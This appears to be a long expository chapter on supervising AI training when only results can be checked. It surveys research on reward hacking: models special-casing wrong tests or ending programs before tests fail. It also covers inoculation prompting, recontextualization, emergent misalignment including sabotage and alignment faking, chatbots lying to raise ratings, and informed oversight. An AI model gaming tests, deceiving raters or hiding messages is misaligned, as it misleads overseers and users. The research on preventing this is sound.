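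If a checker accepts a proof, none of the three worries from the date program affects whether the theorem is true. A proof found by luck is still a proof, an invented account of how the model found it doesn't make it invalid, and a step the supervisor doesn't understand has still passed the check. The supervisor doesn't have to read the proof, which helps when it is very long. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, published in November 2026, consists of 175,187 files. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that two independently written checkers accept all of it.

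The supervisor does have to know what the proof proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. It is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of it, but a different mistake in the statement could turn a hard theorem into an easy one whose proof Lean would accept.

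An AI developer can also supply a correct proof that covers less than a paper's main result. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code before the Hirsch disproof, Xena counts about 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. In one case, the paper proves a conjecture from 1960, but the code proves only a corollary.

Checking a theorem's statement is usually much easier than checking its proof, but it can still be a lot of work. For the classification of finite simple groups, another large theorem with a Lean proof, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions to be sure that the statement is right.

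Relabeling is unusually safe when Lean checks the proof. If a model tries to prove a conjecture but proves only a corollary, the trainer can change the goal to the corollary, and Lean will confirm that the attempt achieves it, just as the simulator confirms the position of a block. Lean checks every step and not just the last line, so it will reject a false step like "3 × 7 = 22".

But Lean checks only the proof. If a system broke into someone's computers to get processing power for its search, Lean would still accept the proof, and a supervisor who forbids break-ins would need another way to detect them.

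Most results that supervisors check establish much less than a proof does. A short answer that matches the key shows only that the two agree, and the key may be wrong. Ren and colleagues' experts found that about 3 percent of the questions they saw had a wrong official answer or no possible answer. The grading also accepted numbers within 5 percent of the official value, so a good guess could be marked correct.

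*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies models that must say whether a function has a bug. A model can prove that a bug exists by supplying an input that makes the function fail when run, but no test can confirm that a function is correct. Test-based training therefore rewards the model for calling a buggy function correct whenever the tests miss the bug.

The supervisor of the date program is in this position when all twelve tests pass. To get the kind of assurance Lean provides, she would need a formal statement of what the program should do for every pair of dates, and a proof that the program meets it. Someone could write that statement in an afternoon for a program that counts days, but it would be much harder to write one for a program that is supposed to give good medical advice.

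## Changing the prompt between sampling and training

Ren and colleagues told models not to take shortcuts when answering. A trainer can also use such instructions to shape what a model learns, by sampling solutions under one prompt and training on them under another. Two experiments from 2025 changed the prompt in opposite directions. In the first, a model learned to cheat on tests from solutions that contained no cheating. In the second, models learned to cheat less even though the reward favored cheating.

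Both experiments resemble the hints in *STaR*, because the model writes its solution under a prompt that the training example doesn't show.

### Removing every cheating solution

For *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini short programming problems, each with one wrong test among its test cases. In one problem, the function has to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test expects 20 for the numbers 10, 20 and 0. A correct program fails this test, so the only way to pass every test is to treat that input as a special case.

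They made the training data in three steps:

1. They sampled ten solutions to each problem under a system prompt (a standing instruction) that told the model to pass the tests, by special-casing if it had to, or lose its reward.
2. They removed the solutions that special-cased a test and picked one of the honest solutions to each problem.
3. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions without the system prompt.

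Under the system prompt, GPT-4o-mini cheated 28 percent of the time. A judge model identified the cheating solutions, and the researchers then inspected the data by hand. The final set had 146 solutions, all honest.

After training, the model cheated significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than before. When the researchers left the system prompt in the training examples, cheating fell, as expected from training on honest solutions.

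They also trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated at high rates before training. Every model cheated more after training without the system prompt than after training with it.

Training on the honest solutions caused nearly as much cheating as training "normally" on solutions that all cheated. A reader fairly objected that this comparison is misleading, because normal training kept the system prompt that encouraged cheating, which is now a known way to limit what a model learns from cheating solutions. When the researchers trained on cheating solutions without the prompt, the model cheated more than in any other condition.

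### What the honest solutions taught

The solutions included the model's reasoning. According to a judge model, the model mentioned test cases in half of the reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32 percent, and noticed that one was wrong in 20 percent. In the problem about the smallest number, the model considered adding a condition to work around the wrong test but then wrote the correct program. Most traces were less suspicious. Azarbal drew ten at random and found two suspicious and one borderline.

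Such data could raise cheating in one model and lower it in another. Suppose, for example, that under the encouraging prompt a model considers special-casing in 60 of 100 attempts and does it in 30. The filter removes those 30. The model still considers special-casing in 30 of the remaining 70, or 43 percent.

Suppose a model learns from this data how often to consider special-casing, but still goes through with it half the times it considers it. If the model used to consider special-casing in 10 percent of its attempts, its cheating rate would rise from 5 percent to about 21 percent. If it used to consider it in 90 percent, the rate would fall from 45 percent to the same 21 percent. A real model might also learn to reject the idea more often, which would reduce cheating in both cases.

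This is roughly how the researchers explain their result. Turner sees the result as support for his view that a reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, including thoughts about cheating that the model did not act on. Readers of the post proposed other causes.

The effect may come partly from *subliminal learning*, in which a model passes on a tendency through data that do not visibly express it, mainly to models that share its starting point. This alone would not explain why GPT-4o-mini's solutions also affected the other models. But the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, so the researchers accept that subliminal learning may have contributed there.

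The filter may also have missed some cheating. Azarbal replied that she had read many of the solutions herself and searched the reasoning for words such as "incorrect" and "test." She found two or three special-cased solutions that the judge had missed, and removed them. The researchers had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed.

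Another reader suspected that the choice of problems explained the result. A filter that mostly removes problems where cheating is easy would leave those where a model mentions cheating but can't easily do it. Azarbal pointed out that the team had sampled ten solutions per problem, which keeps most of the easily cheated problems in the data. Even if the model cheats on a problem 90 percent of the time, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of ten solutions is honest.

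The most useful missing experiment is to train on the programs without the reasoning. If cheating still rose, something in the programs would have to be responsible. Otherwise, the reasoning would almost certainly be the cause. Azarbal agreed that the experiment would be valuable. She also predicted that halving the share of traces that mention tests would reduce the effect by about 40 percent in GPT-4o-mini and 70 percent in the other models.

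The reasoning seems the most likely cause, but the evidence comes from 146 solutions to one kind of problem. The researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why current models cheat. Still, the evidence shows that a supervisor could check every result perfectly and still train a model to cheat more.

### Reversing the prompts

Two months later, a larger group that included the same three researchers tried the opposite change in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz et al., 2025). They first named a behavior that the reward might wrongly encourage, such as lying. They sampled responses under a prompt that discouraged it or a neutral one, and scored them with the usual flawed reward. Then they trained the model as if it had given those responses to a more permissive prompt, such as "lie to the user."

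An honest response then becomes an example of staying honest when the prompt permits lying. If the model lies and is rewarded anyway, the lie becomes an example of lying on request. Neither example trains the model to lie when asked to be honest.

The first test used requests that came with a measure the model could easily game, such as a count of keywords. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each request from GPT-4.1-mini and trained the model on the highest-scoring ones. This normally increases gaming, but with *recontextualization* the model gamed the measure less than it had before training.

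The difference between the two prompts mattered more than the wording of either. When the researchers used the same prompt for sampling and training, gaming increased, even if that prompt discouraged it. Prompts that permitted something irrelevant did not help either.

The second test used programming problems with three visible test cases, the first of which was wrong. A correct program passes two tests, while a program that special-cases the wrong one can pass all three, so cheating can earn a higher reward. Recontextualization generally led to more correct programs and fewer that cheated than ordinary training did. The gap was widest when the researchers told the trained models to do anything to pass the tests.

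In the third test, a lie detector supplied part of the reward. The detector is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and the weaker version caught 70 percent of lies. The researchers used it to score example responses, giving 2 to an undetected lie, 1 to a truthful response and −1 to a detected lie. They trained a reward model to prefer higher-scoring responses, then used that reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B for about 300 steps.

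With these scores, a lie gets 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.1 on average, less than the truth gets. Lying scores higher than telling the truth only if the model learns to tell the kinds of lies that the detector misses.

The researchers measured success with a corrected reward that gives nothing for a deceptive response. On this measure, all four combinations of prompts they tried did better than ordinary training, with or without an instruction to be honest. The combinations also did better than holding the model closer to its starting point. Where that constraint prevented deception, it also kept the model from improving at the task. But recontextualization did not make the model more honest than it was before training, except when the test prompt told it to lie.

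The version published in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference, reports benefits in two other settings. In one, models could overwrite the function that evaluated their code, and in the other, the reward encouraged flattery.

### The price of a misleading prompt

Recontextualization can do worse than ordinary training when the reward is already good. With a detector that caught 95 percent of lies, ordinary training reduced deception from 11.2 to 4.4 percent, and recontextualization reduced it to 6.0 percent. The corrected reward was 1.90 after ordinary training and 1.71 after recontextualization. The difference in deception is small enough that it could be chance. Still, a supervisor who doesn't know how good her detector is can't tell whether she needs recontextualization.

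The method could also teach the model to disobey instructions. In the lie detector setting, every training prompt asked for a lie, but most responses were truthful at the start of training. In the keyword setting, recontextualized models were slightly worse at following general instructions than ordinarily trained ones. A test of general knowledge showed no consistent loss.

A third drawback is that the model becomes harder to provoke into misbehaving. This is usually welcome, but a developer looking for loopholes in a set of tests may need a model that will cheat when asked.

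It is also unclear whether the benefit lasts over long training runs. The method depends on the model behaving differently under the two prompts, so it would help less if training made the behavior more alike. The researchers had not seen this happen, but their runs were short.

### Asking for the behavior one doesn't want

*Inoculation prompting* is a simpler method related to recontextualization. The trainer takes data that contain a bad behavior, adds a request for that behavior to each prompt, and trains the model on the result. Users of the finished model don't see or send the request. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method in *Inoculation Prompting* at about the same time as a group led by Tan, which suggested the name.

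| Method | Prompt while sampling | Prompt while training | Effect on cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solutions, encouragement removed | encourages cheating | neutral | rises, unless the model already cheated a lot |
| Recontextualization | neutral or discourages cheating | more permissive | falls |
| Inoculation prompting | any, since the data are often fixed | requests cheating | falls under ordinary prompts |

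In one test, Wichers and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model entirely on programs that hard-coded the answer to a visible test. They added requests such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case" to the training prompts. With two of the four requests they tried, the model wrote more correct programs than before training. It had apparently learned Python and the expected format from the bad programs without adopting the hard-coding.

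Unrelated instructions, such as not to write in C#, worked much worse, so changing the prompt does not alone explain the result. Prompts that drew more of the bad behavior from the untrained model usually protected better. But small changes in wording can matter. In a test on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave."

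### Anthropic's study of reward hacking

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which applied inoculation to reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks also becomes worse in other ways. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, MacDiarmid's team told a model about several ways of cheating, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents added to its earlier training. They then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. The methods included ending the program before any test could fail and returning an object that counts as equal to everything.

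*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) recounts that after the model learned to cheat at coding, it also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. Researchers call this spread from a narrow behavior to a wide range of bad ones *emergent misalignment*. Inoculation prompting prevented the spread most reliably of the remedies that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried. The model still cheated during training, but a system prompt had told it that cheating was acceptable there.

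The result has held up in some replications but not all. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, using five runs for each condition. The model learned to cheat almost every time, and its scores on three sets of misalignment tests rose. With an inoculation prompt, it still cheated, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute used other open models. They reproduced the cheating but found broader misalignment only on some tests. According to Jose and Stastny, Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from inoculation.

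Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as useful to developers, and the model came to approve of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than a model not trained on the documents. Teaching a model to describe cheating as harmless may therefore not prevent it from becoming misaligned when it learns to cheat. The prompt seems to work because it accompanies each training example, regardless of the model's stated beliefs.

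### Where the cheating goes

The Anthropic study was mainly about keeping cheating from spreading to other misbehavior. *Countdown-Code* (2026) provides evidence on whether models also stop cheating once the prompt is gone. Two Qwen models exploited a loophole almost every time during training with an inoculation prompt, but the cheating almost disappeared when the researchers removed the prompt.

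But a model that cheats under one prompt and not another has still learned how to cheat. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tested what happens when a user asks for the cheating again. They trained three models on programs that hard-coded test answers, using a version of inoculation that mixes in clean examples. The table shows the percentage of new problems on which each model hard-coded an answer.

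| Model | Trained without inoculation, not asked | Inoculated, not asked | Inoculated, asked | Untrained, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.3 | 4.9 | 75.6 | 31.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.5 | 5.3 | 80.1 | 96.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 87.1 | 5.7 | 80.9 | 40.1 |

The second column is an excellent result, although the clean examples probably account for some of it. But the last two columns show that the inoculated Qwen and OLMo models hard-coded answers on request about twice as often as the untrained models did. Gemma already complied with nearly every such request before training.

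A request doesn't have to match the training prompt to bring the behavior back. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that prompts similar in form to the training prompt can trigger broader misalignment in inoculated models, even when they mean the opposite. The problem was smaller but still present when the model trained on its own outputs or on examples that included reasoning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares the internal states that different prompts produce. More of the behavior returned when a prompt produced a state closer to the one from the inoculated training, and this closeness predicted the behavior's return better than similar wording did.

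This matters for the date program because the company's instruction was to make the program pass its tests. In one of their inoculation prompts, Wichers and colleagues told the model that its only concern should be passing the test. An agent inoculated with that prompt might take the company's ordinary request as permission to cheat. None of these experiments covered this case, but it would be easy to check.

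Africa and Holmes propose replacing the English request with an invented token that users can't type, and removing the token before release. This lowered hard-coding on request to 29.7 percent for Qwen and 10.4 percent for OLMo, but only to 73.7 percent for Gemma. The method did not work for flattery or harassment.

Recontextualization should be less prone to this problem. Inoculation trains the model on cheating under the permissive prompt, whereas recontextualization mostly trains it on good behavior under that prompt. This fits the finding that recontextualized models improved most when the test prompt encouraged misbehavior. The two methods have not been compared directly on this point.

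Developers have used inoculation despite this weakness. Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic used it in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Labels that name the method

Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues connect their work to Hindsight Experience Replay, which changes a robot's goal to match the result the robot achieved. They suggest that a trainer could similarly change a model's instruction to match how the model behaved. Recontextualization and inoculation usually add the same sentence to every example, whereas a trainer using hindsight relabeling would ask for cheating only in the examples where the model cheated.

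A goal-conditioned policy that also took the method m as input would be written π(a | s, g, m). Hindsight Instruction Relabeling records only whether an answer was right or wrong, which is part of g. Relabeling by result labeled a run that special-cased the date program's tests as a success at "make these three tests pass." Adding the method changes the label to "make these three tests pass by returning fixed answers for the tested dates." This label is accurate, and an agent trained on it should be less likely to return fixed answers when a user asks only for working code.

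However, someone has to supply m because no function like φ can extract the method from a program. A reader of the recontextualization post suggested using a monitor and adding a request for cheating only to the prompts for responses it flags. This would leave most prompts accurate and do less damage to instruction following. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues replied that the model would still learn from any cheating the monitor missed.

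Suppose that 100 programs pass their tests. Of these, 60 are honest, 30 cheat crudely and 10 cheat subtly. The monitor flags 27 of the crude cheats, 1 of the subtle ones and 3 honest programs. The other 69 programs keep their ordinary instructions, and 12 of them cheat. The share of cheating under ordinary instructions has fallen from 40 to 17 percent. But 9 of the 12 remaining cheats are subtle, compared with 10 of the original 40, so the model still learns to cheat mostly in ways that the monitor rarely catches.

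A trainer who discarded the flagged programs would be left with the same 69 unflagged ones. Relabeling is better only if the 31 labeled examples teach the model to keep all cheating, including the cheating nobody labeled, separate from ordinary requests. One commenter hoped they would, but the post does not test this.

### When the supervisor can't name the method

Recontextualization needs no label for individual examples, which makes it more promising for a supervisor who can check only results. In the keyword setting, a general permissive prompt that told the model to "overfit your response to the evaluation criteria" worked better than one that told it to use a particular trick that would work on the task. In the lie detector setting, recontextualization with a prompt that just told the model to misbehave beat ordinary training. The researchers conclude that developers may not have to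 predict exactly how a model will cheat.

This helps the supervisor of the date program. She doesn't know what a special case looks like in code, but she knows that her only check is a set of twelve tests. She could sample solutions with the prompt "write a program that works for all dates" and train on them with the prompt "do whatever makes these tests pass." The model would have to infer what the second prompt permits, and it could probably produce far more ways to cheat than she could.

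Other experiments make the advantage of general prompts less certain. Wichers and colleagues also trained a model on restaurant reviews in which every review that mentioned the ambiance had a high rating. Prompts that described this pattern precisely protected the model better than vague ones, and prompts about the wrong feature, such as food, did much worse. Jose and Stastny cite two other works in which specific prompts mattered, particularly for complex traits. A general prompt may be enough when the model already understands the bad behavior as a kind of cheating, but the prompt may need to describe an accidental pattern in the data. Wichers and colleagues list the need to know the behavior in advance as a limitation of inoculation.

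The supervisor would also have trouble telling whether the method had worked. The researchers could measure cheating because they knew which test was wrong or had a judge that could detect lies. With hidden tests, she could count most special cases, but not the uses of code whose license the company can't accept. She would have the same trouble choosing an inoculation prompt in the usual way, which requires counting how often each candidate produces the bad behavior.

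*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a label that she could always supply, one that describes how someone evaluated the output rather than the method that produced it. She can truthfully mark each of her examples as "checked only by twelve tests," even if she doesn't know how the agent passed them. If other examples carry labels for stricter checks, a model might learn how the two kinds of work differ, and she could then ask for code that would satisfy an expert reviewer. So far, the evidence consists of two deliberately small experiments on whether such labels can change a model's behavior at all.

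## Human raters who judge after seeing the consequences

A label such as "checked only by twelve tests" records that a check was weak. A supervisor can also strengthen the check by waiting to see what the work leads to. She then judges with hindsight, and the model learns from her better-informed verdict.

Most chatbots learn partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the trainer rewards the chatbot for responses that the reward model scores highly. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a rater who judges advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice can influence her prediction. A chatbot can therefore raise its ratings by making people too optimistic, for example by inventing advantages or leaving out drawbacks.

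### Buying a television

In one example, a simulated customer needs a television with 8K resolution. The shop has three televisions, at $1,021, $1,816 and $1,486, all with only 4K resolution. The customer can see the prices but not the resolutions. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings says that the first and third have 8K, so the customer chooses the cheaper of the two. A chatbot trained with hindsight says that none of them do, and the customer buys nothing.

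Liang and colleagues give a score of 1 if the customer buys a product with the required feature, −1 if the product lacks it, and 0 if the customer buys nothing. If the customer also cares about price, the score for a suitable product is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

Theoretical work on RLHF often assumes that a rater prefers the first of two responses with probability σ(β(R₁ − R₂)). Here R₁ and R₂ are the values she sees in the responses, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and β measures how consistently she picks the better one. Suppose β is 2 and she compares the two chatbots.

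| When she judges | Value of the false advice | Value of the honest advice | Chance she prefers the false advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the conversation | 1 (expected) | 0 | 88% |
| After the television arrives | −1 | 0 | 12% |

The rater in the first row reasons sensibly, since the purchase would have been a good one if the chatbot had told the truth. But her mistake, unlike a random error, always favors the misleading chatbot, and training rewards the chatbot for causing it.

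### Simulating the consequences first

Real consequences take time, and it would be wrong to let people follow bad advice just to collect better ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation* (RLHS) therefore simulates them:

1. The chatbot advises a customer, who decides what to buy.
2. A *world model*, which predicts how events unfold, generates the outcome, such as the arrival of a television that turns out to be 4K.
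3. The rater sees the conversation and the outcome, and then gives feedback.
4. The trainer uses this feedback as in ordinary RLHF.

The rater learns only about the product the customer bought under *partial hindsight*, and gets the full information under *oracle hindsight*. During training, the language model Llama-3.1-70B played both the customer and the rater, comparing the service at two shops. People took part only in separate studies.

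### What the theory covers

The value of what happens in the N steps after a conversation ends at step k is

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), for t from k to k + N,

where aₜ is what the customer does, θ stands for her preferences, and γ is a discount factor below 1. An immediate rater estimates U from her own beliefs about the world, which the conversation has shaped. With hindsight, the outcome comes from the world model's beliefs instead. The trainer can keep those independent of the advice by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The advice still affects what the customer buys, but it no longer affects what the product turns out to be.

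Liang and colleagues therefore argue that the method works even if the outcomes come from the AI's own world model. The world model may be wrong, but nothing the chatbot says can change the model's errors, so the chatbot has no incentive to try.

Their formal proof concerns a different matter, which is how far ahead to simulate. If every reward lies between r_min and r_max, looking only N steps ahead changes the difference in utility between two policies by at most

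γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

A second result includes the same margin in the formula for the rater's preference. A long enough simulation therefore brings her choices arbitrarily close to those of a rater who sees everything that happens afterward.

The first version of *RLHS* also explicitly assumes that the rater can accurately estimate the rewards received so far and that the AI's output doesn't affect how the world responds to a person's actions. The second assumption is reasonable for advice on buying one television, but less so for investment advice that moves the market. Neither result limits the damage from an inaccurate world model.

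### Shops, restaurants and courses

In the marketplace experiments, products had eight features, each described as present, absent or unspecified. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each chatbot. They trained the chatbots with PPO and with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction and utility each on a scale from −1 to 1.

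| Feedback in training | PPO: satisfaction | PPO: utility | DPO: satisfaction | DPO: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

The simulated customers were very satisfied with the chatbots trained on immediate ratings, but on average they would have done better to buy nothing. Training on hindsight ratings made their average utility positive, though it could not have reached 1 because some shops had no suitable product.

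In one experiment, Llama-2-7B also served as its own world model. Its predictions were less accurate than those of the 70-billion-parameter model, but PPO still reached a utility of 0.12. This supports the theoretical argument, although the consequences in this shop are very simple. The world model mainly has to predict whether a product has a feature, and the first version describes the system as giving the rater "ground truth information about the outcome."

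The version published in 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, adds restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. A diner might care about the freshness of the fish, and a student about whether a course offers a certificate. Hindsight ratings again produced better-aligned advice than immediate ratings, with both PPO and DPO. But these settings follow the same template as the shop, with eight features and three price bands, so they provide little evidence about harder kinds of advice.

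### People choosing products

The main human study had 200 online participants and ten shopping scenarios. Each participant received a requirement, asked one of two Llama-3-8B chatbots about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. All participants rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. A return counted as regret.

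| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Second rating | Utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback made false claims in 80 percent of the scenarios, and the other made none. Their first ratings were almost identical, so a shop that asked for ratings at checkout would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

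The differences are large, and Liang and colleagues report very small p-values for them. The p-values probably overstate the certainty, since participants in the same group saw the same prewritten chatbot replies. The purchases were also imaginary, and someone who had really spent $1,021 on the wrong television might be angrier than the second ratings suggest.

### Honesty outside the shop

Training on the shopping data also changed the chatbots' scores on general tests. On TruthfulQA, which uses questions designed to prompt a model to repeat falsehoods, hindsight training raised the original model's score, while training on immediate feedback lowered it. The next table gives results for Llama-3-8B on two other benchmarks. HaluEval measures how often a model correctly judges whether a text contains invented information. The TrustLLM column gives a correlation measuring how well the model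 judges whether a use of personal data is appropriate.

| Model | HaluEval: answers | HaluEval: dialogue | HaluEval: summaries | TrustLLM: privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.615 |
| Immediate feedback | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.603 |
| Hindsight | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.664 |

The gains on HaluEval are 1 to 4 percentage points, on a yes-or-no task where random guessing would be right about half the time. The losses from immediate feedback are larger, up to 7 points. The evidence that bad feedback in one setting can cause harm in others is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that hindsight makes a model more honest in general.

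### When the simulation is wrong

A chatbot that can't influence the world model can still learn to exploit that model's errors. Suppose a warranty costs $100 and pays $400 if the television breaks. In the world model's simulations, half of all televisions break, but the real rate is one in twenty. The warranty therefore gains the customer an average of 0.5 × 400 − 100 = $100 in simulation but loses them an average of $80 in reality. Raters who see simulated outcomes will prefer the chatbot that recommends the warranty, and more training will make it do so more often.

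No one has been manipulated in this example, and leaving the conversation out of the prompt would not help. If the chatbot and the world model are the same model, they may share a false belief, so the simulated outcome would confirm the chatbot's mistake.

Liang and colleagues expect the method to improve as world models become more capable, and they do not require those models to be aligned. More accurate predictions would help, but a capable model could also slant its predictions toward outcomes that make some advice look good, and a rater who sees only the simulation could not tell.

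The simulated customers could be wrong too. To check them, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten shopping scenarios. Llama-3.1-70B's preferences matched the majority's every time, and its actions matched people's with 95 percent accuracy. Everyone in these scenarios had the same stated requirement, and majority voting removed most of the remaining disagreement.

Predicting individuals is much harder. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that a language model predicted individual buyers' choices with 61.6 percent accuracy, and concludes that this is too low to replace human evaluation. A world model trained to satisfy the typical customer could therefore approve advice that is bad for an unusual one.

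*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) uses real conversations to correct such errors. Several models simulate a user from a written description, and judges compare the simulated behavior with what the user actually did. Another model then revises the description based on the differences. The method needs records of real behavior, which are scarce for new kinds of advice.

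### Harms that come later

A shorter simulation can miss more, because its margin of error after N steps is γᴺ⁺¹ times the largest possible difference between two policies. With γ = 0.9, the margin is 31 percent of that difference after 10 steps and 0.5 percent after 50. With γ = 0.99, which gives the distant future more weight, it is still 60 percent after 50 steps.

In the shop, the rater learns only whether the television has the right features. If it breaks after two years, the rater will already have given the advice a good rating.

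*Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) studies the same difficulty in Freeciv, a long strategy game. A player's current score often doesn't match the eventual outcome, and ordinary language-model judges have trouble recognizing when this happens. The researchers save positions, play on from them, and use the actual outcomes to train a judge that can evaluate a position early. This method relies on returning to saved positions, which isn't possible in a field like medicine, where a doctor can't restore a patient to an earlier state to try another treatment.

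### Good outcomes from bad advice

Liang and colleagues describe a case where hindsight training failed. A customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models have them, at $950 and $770, and it is unclear from the description whether a third, at $584, does. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 model met the requirement, and the customer bought it.

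This purchase scores 770/950 = 0.81 on the study's measure, which is fairly good. The racks are adjustable, so a rater who learns only about the purchased dishwasher has no reason to complain. A rater with oracle hindsight would also learn about the cheaper one.

A rater who knows all the consequences may still not know whether the chatbot persuaded the customer honestly. Suppose the chatbot falsely says that only one television is left, and the customer hurries to buy it and finds it ideal. The purchase scores 1. The rater can read the claim in the conversation, but unless someone shows her the stock records, the good outcome makes her less likely to question it.

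Hindsight would help the supervisor of the date program detect some unapproved methods. In a similar example from Liang and colleagues, a rater prefers code that fits a curve perfectly to the given points, until a test on new data shows that it predicts badly. A simulated year of use would likewise expose a program that returns 29 for one fixed pair of dates. It would expose code with an unacceptable license only if someone thought to include a complaint from the copyright holder in the simulation. Rewarding later outcomes can also encourage a model to find unapproved methods, so a technique called MONA removes those outcomes from training.

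### What a mistaken rater's approval reveals

Raters will misunderstand some behavior even with hindsight. In *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose that trainers can still learn from these raters' feedback by treating it as a judgment of what the raters *believed* had happened.

In one example, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Instead, it moved between the ball and the camera and only appeared to grasp it, and the raters approved. A trainer who takes their approval at face value will reward the hand for blocking the view. If she knows the raters believed the hand had grasped the ball, she can infer from their approval that they value grasping.

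This correction works only if the feedback contains enough information. Lang and Forré illustrate the point with a security vulnerability in a program. Suppose a rater gives these scores to three programs that all do their job:

| Program | Has a vulnerability | Rater notices it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | 1 |
| B | yes | no | 1 |
| C | yes | yes | −4 |

The rater's scores for A and B would be the same whether she hates vulnerabilities or doesn't care about them, so we need program C to tell which is true. If the value of a program is the sum of the values of its features, a vulnerability is worth −5 to her, and she would have given B a score of −4 if she had understood it. She doesn't have to notice every vulnerability, but she must sometimes notice each kind of bad feature that matters.

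The trainer also needs to know what the rater believed about each program. Lang and Forré relax this requirement with *belief model covering*, which lets the trainer use a broader model of the rater's beliefs instead of an exact one. They suggest building the broader model from the internal representations of a large AI model adapted to mimic human raters, but this proposal is preliminary and they have not tested it.

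Hindsight could supply cases like program C. If a simulated intruder breaks in through the vulnerability, the rater learns that it exists, and her score then shows how much she minds. In the license problem, the trainer could learn from a single objection to copied code that the company cares about licenses. To apply that knowledge to other programs, the trainer would still need a way to find copied code that the rater missed.

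## Approving only methods the supervisor understands

A rater who sees the consequences of an action may still not know how it worked. For example, copied code with a license the company can't accept runs just as well as original code, so a rater who only runs it won't notice the problem. In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked what a supervisor must know for her rewards to encourage the behavior she wants, which he called the *informed oversight* problem. He answered that she must know whatever the agent knows about how good its action is.

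Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work, states the problem formally. An agent A produces an output y. The output's true value to the supervisor is U(y), and she gives it a reward B(y). Errors in the reward are acceptable as long as A can't predict them. If A can predict that B(y) will be too high for some kind of output, it can get more reward by producing that kind than by doing good work.

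Even a supervisor who is smarter than the agent can have this problem, because the agent may have thought of something she did not. Suppose the agent has to fill in part of a Sudoku grid in a way that leads to a full solution. It solves the whole puzzle and hands in half. The supervisor may be unable to tell whether that half can be completed, but the agent can prove that it can by showing her the rest.

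Suppose the agent has to draw a cat without hiding a secret message in the picture. Anyone who knows the code can quickly prove that a message is there, but there is no short proof that a picture contains none. A commenter on the Arbital entry draws this distinction and asks how a supervisor can get the arguments against an output, since the agent benefits only from giving her the arguments in favor.

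### Plagiarism and network defense

In Christiano's original example, an agent writes a critical essay using a library so large that the supervisor can read only a few of its books. She wants original work. Suppose she gives an original essay 6 points and another essay 9 because it is better written. She would have given the second essay 0 if she had known it was copied from an obscure book. The agent has access to the source, so training on her scores teaches it to copy.

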